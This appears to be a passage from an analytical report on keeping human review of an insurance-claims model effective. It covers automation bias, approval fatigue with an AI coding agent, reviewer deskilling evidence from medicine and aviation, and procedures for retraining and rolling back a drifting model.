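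People also tend to handle the first failure after a reliable period especially badly, because they have learned that checking is unnecessary (the first-failure effect). The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had a short reliable period of ten correct suggestions at the start, and users of a model that has worked for a year have had a much longer one.

People who have only been monitoring a system need time to understand the situation when they take over. In a simulated navigation task, people who had relied on an expert system took longer to make decisions after it failed and understood less about what was happening. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered less well from failures when the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

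Eighteen experiments, mostly with students, give a rough idea of the size of these effects. People generally performed better with more automation while it worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. After a complete breakdown, they generally performed worse with more automation, and the correlation was −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured it. The correlation was about −0.90 when comparing automation that chose the action with automation that only analysed information, but this figure comes from just two experiments.

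Errors in band C are not rare, and the insurance reviewer knows that each claim there is doubtful. Missed errors are a more serious problem in the random audits of band A, where an auditor normally finds about one error in 100 claims. If auditors miss more errors when errors are rare, the insurer will underestimate the model's error rate when it is relying on the audits to reveal hidden drift.

The first-failure effect can also persist when a router flags doubtful claims for review, because the flag doesn't show what is wrong with the claim. After the court ruling on water damage, the model's refusals look exactly like those that reviewers have rightly accepted for years.

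A person reviewing a claim starts with a complete file and can read it at any speed, so the time needed to understand the situation matters much less than it does for someone who has a few seconds to understand a street scene through a car's cameras.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, as state law required. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the agent answered "No". The car then passed it too, while the stop arms were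 still out, but there was no crash.

Automation bias does not explain this mistake very well, because the car had stopped correctly and had not suggested answering no. The agent was also not watching for a rare event without warning, since the question was specifically about a school bus. The review turned a correct action into an illegal one, so the error counts toward f, not m, in the formula above.

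*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven driverless vehicle companies, asks whether the agent who gave a wrong answer about a stationary bus had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delayed the images. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. The average delay between a car and a US agent is 150 milliseconds, which seems too short to explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

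Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but this one did not. Since waiting behind a bus does little harm and passing one can kill a child, a sensible rule would require a second agent to agree before the car moves off. If each agent wrongly cleared the car to pass one such bus in 100, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so for one in 10,000. The delay from waiting for a second agent would matter more in a blackout.

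A single mistake is weak evidence of how accurate remote agents are in general. Calculating their error rate also requires the number of questions they answer, and all seven companies Markey's office approached refused to say how often their agents step in.

### Approving an AI agent's requests by habit

People who supervise AI agents may answer dozens of questions in an hour, most of them about harmless actions. Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for most of its plans. In this mode, software decides which actions to block instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says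 one reason for the change was that users approve 97% of permission requests.

Most of the requests are probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people approve by habit. A better test is how often people stop commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports such a test in a blog post about the change. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier that screens commands in auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

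Anthropic benefits commercially if users accept auto mode, and the result depends on which dangerous commands the testers saw. Still, approval by habit would explain the decline within a session. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do seem to exercise judgement when decisions are infrequent and each covers a lot of work.

The earlier calculation for a $50,000 payment assumed that the reviewer would stop 80% of mistakes, which made a $10 check worthwhile if the chance of a mistake was above one in 4,000. These figures would raise that threshold to one in 680 for a reviewer who stopped 13.6% of mistakes, and to one in 250 for one who stopped 5%. Above those thresholds the check would still be worth $10, but most of the wrong payments would go through. This is another reason to ask for approval selectively.

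### Trust after a failure

Once people have seen a model fail, they may reject its correct answers as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this "algorithm aversion." In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their own reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

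Later research shows that people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. Experienced claims reviewers may respond more like the forecasters, especially after three weeks of correcting the model's mistakes.

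In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The insurer could apply this to payments, for example by letting reviewers change the model's suggested amount by up to 5%. It is harder to apply to a decision to approve or refuse.

These experiments measured people's choices soon after they had seen an algorithm perform. They can't show how long a team that has experienced a real failure would distrust the repaired model. The insurer would have to find out by checking a sample of overturned answers and tracking how many were right.

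Routing may also prolong distrust, because it gives reviewers an unrepresentative view of the model. Even after a successful repair, a reviewer who handles only band C would see mistakes in nearly one in four claims, although the model's overall error rate had returned to 4%. Regular figures for the model's accuracy on all claims would give reviewers a fairer picture, if the figures come from recent checks.

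Distrust of the model doesn't harm individual decisions if reviewers don't see its answers, because they have nothing to overturn. But managers who distrust the repaired model may keep people on work that it does better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement tasks. Continuing to review everything once the model works again could therefore add errors as well as costs.

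### What less accurate reviewers cost the insurer

Suppose that visible drift has begun and the reviewers, who see the model's answers, have lost faith in it. They now catch 95% of its mistakes but overturn 16.5% of its correct answers. In band B, where the model is wrong on 13% of claims, their error rate is

0.13 × 0.05 + 0.87 × 0.165 = 15%

They are catching nearly all the model's errors, yet they make more errors than it does.

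To keep the calculation simple, suppose their error rate is 15% in every band. A claim should now go to a reviewer only when

p × 200 > 10 + 0.15 × 200

which is when p exceeds 20%. The routing threshold has doubled from 10%, and band B is below it. Leaving band B to the model costs $52,000 a day, for 260 errors. Reviewing it costs $80,000, of which $20,000 pays for the reviews and $60,000 for the reviewers' 300 errors.

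| Bands reviewed under visible drift | Daily cost, reviewers wrong on 5% | Daily cost, reviewers wrong on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| B and C | $88,000 | $148,000 |
| All | $200,000 | $400,000 |

If the insurer had hired 50 extra people to review band B, their work would increase its losses. Sending the band back to the model would save $28,000 a day, or $560,000 over a 20-day repair, plus any savings in wages. Reviewing band C is still clearly worthwhile, because the model gets 60% of those claims wrong. On a normal day, that review would barely pay, costing $40,000 compared with $46,000 for leaving the claims to the model.

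An operator that calculated its threshold when everything was working may therefore be using the wrong error rate for its reviewers as well as for the model. A worse model is a reason to send people more cases, but worse reviewing is a reason to send them fewer, so the insurer needs current estimates of both error rates before it can tell which way to move the threshold.

### Designs that make reviewers more accurate

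A warning about a particular output can help people who see the model's answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

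The trial can't show how much each part of the warning contributed. For a failing model, the traffic light seems more promising because it can change from case to case. The benchmark figure could do harm by giving reviewers a reason to check less, if the insurer kept telling them that the model was right 96% of the time after drift had reduced this to 90%. The traffic light could also fail after the court ruling, if all three rating models had learned the old rule.

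Another approach is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. This leaves a record of their original judgement, but they may still abandon it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed each case independently before seeing an AI prediction. The study still found an automation bias rate of 7%, which counts the times a participant gave up a correct assessment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe, which is a concern when reviewers have a growing backlog.

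To prevent this, the insurer could make the first decision final when it matches the model's, and send the claim to a second reviewer when it doesn't. The second reviewer would also decide without seeing the earlier answers. If all the mistakes are independent and each reviewer is wrong on 5% of claims, this reduces the errors in band C on a normal day from 50 to about 24. The extra reviews, about 257 of them, cost $2,570 and save $5,130 in errors.

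Under visible drift, the same procedure increases errors, because a second opinion from a model is useful only while the model is reasonably accurate on the cases in question. The model now gets 60% of band C wrong, so a reviewer's decision is more likely to be wrong when the model agrees with it. The procedure would require 590 extra reviews and produce about 60 errors, compared with 50 if the insurer ignored the model and accepted the first reviewer's decision.

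*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that reviewers give a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides the machine, which makes agreement the easier choice. The paper recommends auditing a sample of agreements too. Without such audits, errors that a reviewer has accepted are hard to find because nothing distinguishes them from the correct answers the reviewer accepted.

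Seeding adds cases with known errors to the reviewers' work. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The insurer could add 50 old claims with wrong answers to band C each day, at a cost of $500, and count how many the reviewers accept. Over five days, reviewers who accept 5% of wrong answers would miss about 12 or 13 of the 250 seeded claims, while reviewers who accept 15% would miss about 37 or 38. An alarm set at 23 misses would detect the higher rate more than 99% of the time and raise a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100.

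Seeding could also make the audits of band A more reliable by making errors less rare. If the insurer adds ten claims with wrong answers to the 100 it audits each day, an auditor will normally find about 11 errors in 110 claims instead of one in 100. The insurer would have to remove the seeded claims before estimating the model's error rate, and make sure none of them led to a real payment or refusal.

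Seeded claims can only contain errors that somebody has already recognised. Reviewers who had not heard about the court ruling could catch every seeded error and still refuse valid claims for water damage. The insurer should have someone who knows the new rule decide a few dozen water damage claims as soon as possible, including some that would have been refused under the old rule, and add them to the seeded set. It should also seed some correct answers, because a reviewer who had stopped trusting the model and overturned everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of errors.

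## How relying on a model affects people's ability to replace it

Careful reviewers still make mistakes if they have forgotten how to decide a claim, or never learned. The insurer's 25 reviewers see only band C. If the model has handled everything else for years, the 50 extra people that band B needs under visible drift may be badly out of practice. Even a small loss of skill would matter, because reviewing band B is worthwhile at a 5% error rate but not at 8%.

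### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where computers ran the plant in normal conditions and human operators watched and took over when something went wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so experienced operators may lose theirs after years of monitoring. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

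Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall facts more easily when they use them often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

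Bainbridge also argued against graceful degradation in computers, meaning a gradual decline in performance. People find such a decline hard to notice, so "automatic systems should fail obviously". Passing cases to people is compatible with this advice if the hand-over makes the fault visible.

Relying on a model can weaken its human fallback in at least three ways. People can lose a skill they once had, new staff may never learn it, and people may give up sooner on difficult cases once the model's help is gone.

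### Losing a skill: evidence from colonoscopy

The review *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the centres had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen.

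After introducing the software, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

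The study was observational, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations are another possible explanation.

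Part of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell most, by 12.1 percentage points, at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%. But it fell at all four centres.

In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials comparing aided and unaided colonoscopies exaggerate the benefit of AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

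Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years of experience to forget a skill. A change in attention is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, perhaps because they were waiting for the software to point something out.

Later studies did not find the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible.

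The average rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this doesn't show that they improved. Three of those with the lowest rates did few colonoscopies in the final phase, which raised the average. The rate hardly changed in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors can improve in that time for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

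The timing of the measurements may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the insurer's reviewers would perform worst in the first days after taking over from the model. In a reply to letters about their study from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, Budzyń and colleagues rightly call their work hypothesis-generating. Their result is not strong evidence of permanent deskilling.

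### Which skills fade

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) turned off.

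The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five of 48 cases in each of the two manual conditions and in one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the manual conditions.

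The pilots had more frequent and serious problems with thinking tasks. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to, they missed an assigned altitude in five of 32 cases, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures after the experimenters disabled the automatic warnings.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the results show which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. The pattern matches a 1971 experiment they describe, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

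Deciding an insurance claim is much more like navigating than steering, because a reviewer has to remember what the policy covers, notice what is missing from the file and work out which facts matter. The insurer should expect these skills to need regular practice. Paying attention while the machine works may also help, since the pilots' performance on cognitive tasks was related to how often their minds wandered when they used automation.

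### An accounting team without its software

The case closest to the insurer's is an IT service company that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). Its managers decided to stop using their software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks long-lasting property, such as computers and buildings, and its loss of value over time. The software had handled both the accounting and the reports, and appeared to work well.

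Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe accountants at a company who struggled with a process after losing the system that had automated it. Their loss of skill disrupted their daily work and the company's processes, but they and the company eventually recovered by adopting coping strategies.

According to *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, the effect of automation on workers' skills may not be obvious until the system is gone. When accountants use software to produce an accurate report on time, the report doesn't show what they could do alone. Similarly, an insurer that measures only how accurately its staff decide claims with a model's help doesn't learn how accurately they would decide them without it.

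Losing some skills is a normal result of automation and often harmless. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that it becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over. The study covers a single company, so it can't show how common this is. The company's managers also chose to discontinue the software, whereas a model can fail when no one has planned for it.

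### Never acquiring the skill

The insurer will eventually hire reviewers who have never worked without the model. If the model decides all the routine claims, these reviewers will have to learn from the difficult claims in band C without first seeing ordinary ones.

But learning with AI doesn't necessarily produce weaker professionals. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their colonoscopies, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also appeared to spend slightly longer looking, although the records of examination time were incomplete.

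With only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily reflect who those doctors were, however many patients they examined. The trainees also still did the whole examination themselves, and the software pointed out things they might have missed. New reviewers don't get this practice when a claims model takes the routine cases. The insurer could copy the more promising arrangement by having trainees decide a mix of claims from all three bands and then showing them where the model disagreed.

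### Giving up sooner

People can also perform worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. One group could use an assistant, based on GPT-5, that already had the solution to each problem. After about ten minutes, the experimenters removed the assistant without warning and gave that group three more problems to solve alone. The control group worked without AI throughout.

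The table shows the results on those last three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
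| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

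The effect may depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated. The groups scored similarly on a test beforehand, but it contained only three easy problems.

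These experiments are weak evidence of how quickly an experienced professional loses a skill. The control group had just spent ten minutes practising, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers, so some of the gap is due to missed practice. The participants were also online volunteers on a fixed payment, with little reason to persist. A claims reviewer has years of practice and more reason to persist, because their job depends on it.

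The experiments provide good evidence that taking help away can affect performance immediately. An insurance reviewer who gives up on a claim might refer it to a colleague or ask the customer for unnecessary documents rather than leave it blank. The insurer should watch for an increase in both during the first days of a fallback. A 15-minute experiment can't show whether the effect would last for weeks, or grow after years of using a model.

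### Why a better model can leave a weaker fallback

An organisation can choose to let its people's skills decline even when it understands the consequences. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows why, using a mathematical model in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. The organisation pays for practice and training, and bears the full cost of missed errors. Skills fade over time, and new training takes effect only after a delay.

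The model measures the ability to detect errors with a standard index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors detected, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases wrongly flagged, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Under the model's assumptions, the square of this index is a simple sum:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

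When an AI checker is very good, additional human skill prevents few errors, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. If the checker then fails, the organisation can rely only on what people can detect without special training and whatever skill remains.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the strongest checker contributes 16 to the sum of 16.73, human skill contributes 0.48 and the baseline 0.25. The organisation detects 99.3% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the checker fails, the sum drops to 0.73 and detection falls to 21.5%.

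| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker is acting reasonably by its own standards. Over a long period it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. If a control required it to detect at least half the errors at all times, it would have to spend more on skills, which would raise its total costs by about 15%.

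These figures depend on invented parameters, so they can't predict outcomes at a real company. The result also holds only if people and the checker are substitutes, and some tools make expert judgement more valuable instead. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. Under hidden drift, the insurer wouldn't know that it needed its reserve of skilled people.

The paper's calculation of how much skill to hold in reserve is more widely useful. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 during a failure, keeps 90% of its skill from one period to the next, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. It must start with a skill level of 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, to still have 1 in the last period before the training helps.

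For the insurer, the loss of capable staff before the failure is likely to matter more. Suppose it listed 50 former claims handlers as a reserve when it introduced the model, and every month 10% of those still able to do the job left or became too rusty. After a year, only 14 would be ready. If retraining the others took eight weeks, they would not be ready in time to help during a 20-day repair of the model.

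Gan and Gan also point out that an organisation can accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the permitted rate from 5% to 20% would increase worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any additional skill. Similarly, the insurer could tell rusty reviewers to refer more claims to senior colleagues, provided those colleagues have time.

### Regular practice without the model

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. Several regulators require something similar. According to Gan and Gan, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to work. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings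 in the previous 90 days.

The evidence that practice helps is mostly observational. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways that affect their performance, and an insurer can't use the study to work out how many claims a reviewer needs to decide each month. Keeping records of practice also matters. After the US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did it.

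Suppose each of the insurer's 50 reserve reviewers spends one day a month on band B claims. Together they would review 2,000 claims a month, at a cost of $20,000 a month or $240,000 a year. Having enough people to review band B during one 20-day drift saves the same $240,000, so the practice would pay for itself only if such a drift occurred at least once a year. Practising on band C would be much cheaper, because somebody has to review those claims anyway. The insurer could add a few band B claims to keep the practice relevant.

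The random audits of band A can also serve as practice if reviewers decide each claim before seeing the model's answer. With 100 audits a day shared among 25 reviewers, each would get four claims a day. These would be mostly easy, so they won't replace practice on harder claims.

### Drills with the model switched off

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. They give no measurements of how well this works, and the Polish study is a reason for caution. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided work than most drills would provide. If detection fell because the doctors lost skill, that much practice did not prevent the loss. The fall could also have come from a change in patients or attention, in which case the study doesn't show whether drills preserve skill.

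Evidence from medical education is more encouraging. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for particular skills. This suggests that exercises can replace some routine work, although the finding is about learning a skill rather than keeping it.

A drill should also prepare people for unfamiliar failures. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The insurer could give reviewers a batch of old claims and an invented court ruling, and ask them to decide which claims the ruling affected. Reviewers would then practise the skill they needed when the rules on water damage changed. Repeating the water-damage ruling would mainly test their memory of it.

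Drills can also reveal practical problems, such as reviewers no longer having access to a database that the model uses. The insurer should run some drills at full speed, with the usual number of claims and the real handover procedure.

### Tests of unaided performance

Practice records show how much work people have done but not how well they can do it. US reactor operators also take an annual operating test, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately auditing performance with and without AI.

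For the insurer, a useful test would show whether the reserve reviewers' error rate had risen from 5% to 8%, the break-even point for band B. A test using about 550 claims with known answers would cost $5,500 and detect that rise about nine times in ten, with a false alarm about one time in 20. Split among 50 people, that is 11 claims each, which is far too few to judge an individual, because each person would average fewer than one mistake at either error rate.

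The test should use claims like those people would receive in a failure, and give reviewers the same information and time as they would have then. Like the seeded claims described earlier, it should include correct model decisions as well as wrong ones. By repeating the test after different intervals without practice, the insurer could estimate for itself how quickly skills fade and decide how often people need to practise, instead of adopting a 90-day rule from aviation.

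### Asking for an attempt first

Reviewers can practise the task during ordinary work if the interface requires them to make a decision before it shows the model's answer, which the previous section described as a way to reduce automation bias. The closest evidence for an effect on later performance is Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints. That comparison was not randomised, and asking for a hint differs from making a first attempt, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

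For the insurer, the method adds little work in band C, where a person makes the final decision anyway. In band A, requiring an attempt on every claim would mean reviewing 7,000 claims a day, which would defeat the purpose of the model. The interface could instead require an attempt on a small random sample of these claims and show reviewers soon afterwards whether they were right. Without that feedback, they could repeat the same mistake for months.

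## Repairing the model: recalibration, retraining and rollback

Reviewers limit the damage from a failing model, but they cost money every day and do not fix the model. Repairing it can take weeks, most of them spent finding out what is wrong, collecting correct answers and testing the new version. Training itself can be very quick. Brom and Weigang trained one of their models on 4,000 labelled requests in 17 seconds.

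### The steps of a repair

The table shows how the insurer might spend a 20-day repair.

| Step | What it needs | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alarm, and a check that it is not a false one | 1 |
| Diagnose | Someone who can read the wrong outputs and inspect the incoming data | 2–3 |
| Gather labels | Reviewed claims from after the change, including a random sample | 4–11 |
| Retrain and test | Engineers, and labelled claims kept out of training | 12–13 |
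| Canary release | A way to split claims between two models, and quick labels | 14–16 |
| Full release | The old model, ready to take over again | 17–20 |

The diagnosis determines which repair makes sense. Corrupted data need fixing at the source, a bad update calls for a rollback, and a court ruling calls for retraining.

Recalibration can start as soon as the first labels arrive. After visible drift, the insurer needs to know whether band B's error rate is above the 10% threshold, and 200 labels were too few to determine this. If 600 labels show an error rate of 13%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.3% to 15.7%. Those labels cost $6,000, and reviewing band B then saves $12,000 a day, provided the insurer has enough reviewers. After hidden drift, the same exercise would show that no threshold helps much.

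Retraining needs more evidence. Sadeghian and colleagues let their system retrain only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. The insurer's model would narrowly meet the last condition, since its accuracy falls from 96% to 90%. The training window starts at the estimated beginning of the drift so that the new model doesn't learn the old pattern, but this can discard data that is still valid. The court ruling changed only the answers on water damage, so the insurer could drop its old water-damage claims and keep the rest.

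The new model then goes through a canary release. In the version Sadeghian and colleagues tested, it first decides 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. It then decides every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model keeps producing answers in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the new model is more than three percentage points less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

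To replace the old model for good, the new one must also win often enough on the cases where only one of them is right. If the new model alone is right on *a* cases and the old model alone on *b*, the requirement is

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

Suppose that on 600 claims the old model makes 60 errors and the new one 24, with 12 in common. Then *a* is 48, *b* is 12 and the result is 4.6, so the new model is clearly better. If the new model made 54 errors, 30 of them in common, the result would be only 0.8. In that case the insurer would keep the old model, although the new one would make about 100 fewer errors a day.

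After concept drift, a new model that has learned the new rule should disagree with the old one, so frequent disagreement can be a poor reason to roll back. When labels are slow to arrive, a team that relies on disagreement alone can reject a good model. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore act on disagreement only if the new model also gives the same answer to every case while the old model's answers still vary.

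Slow labels delay a repair three times: before training, and again in each stage of the canary release. If detection is quick, the total time is roughly

(τ + T) + (τ + C₁) + (τ + C₂)

where τ is the label delay, T is the time it takes for enough new cases to arrive for training, and C₁ and C₂ are the same for the two canary stages. With a label delay of 90 days, the insurer would spend 270 days just waiting for labels. If reviewers decide the necessary claims within a day, it would spend three. This is a good reason to keep reviewers working during a repair, even when their decisions save little money directly.

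### How retraining can make a model worse

Corrupted data are one danger, because a model fitted to them will be wrong again once somebody fixes the fault. Automatic checks catch the obvious cases. Sadeghian and colleagues flag a field if its mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from normal, if too many of its values are missing, or if it stays stuck at one value. These and a few related checks caught 99.9% of the corrupted cases when the fault replaced values at random, but only 0.5% when it was designed to avoid detection by changing the units in part of the data and deleting some values. The checks could also miss a single repair shop that bills in cents.

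After a rollback caused by corrupted data, Sadeghian and colleagues' system normally does not retrain until 200 cases in a row have been clean. On a stream built to test this rule, the system was 67.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% with a fixed waiting period, which was still blocking retraining when real drift began. The researchers timed the drift to produce this situation, so the test shows that the rule can help but not how much it usually would.

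Retraining can also fail because there are too few labels. Brom and Weigang compared Laya, the decision model they could train themselves, with the commercial model Jev. They measured how many labels Laya needed before they could show that it was at most two percentage points less accurate than Jev. It needed 250 for financial tweets, 4,000 for everyday requests and 8,000 for news headlines. For ratings of political claims, no number they tried was enough. An operator can't rely on a figure from another task, but it can train on increasing shares of its own labels and see whether accuracy is still rising.

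The reviewers who provide the labels have biases too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical data. People's judgements depend on how often they see a positive case, so the experiment varied how common positives were among test cases with known answers. Combining several people's answers does not always remove this bias. Using the test cases to correct people's probability judgements worked better, and models trained on the corrected labels were better at detecting rare events. The insurer could use its seeded claims to correct its reviewers' judgements in the same way.

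### Why labels from routed cases mislead

Labels take the least extra work to collect from cases that people were already reviewing, but these cases differ from the rest. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that several deferral methods sent people a disproportionate share of cases from the less common class. In tests on a set of tweets, every deferred case came from that class at some settings.

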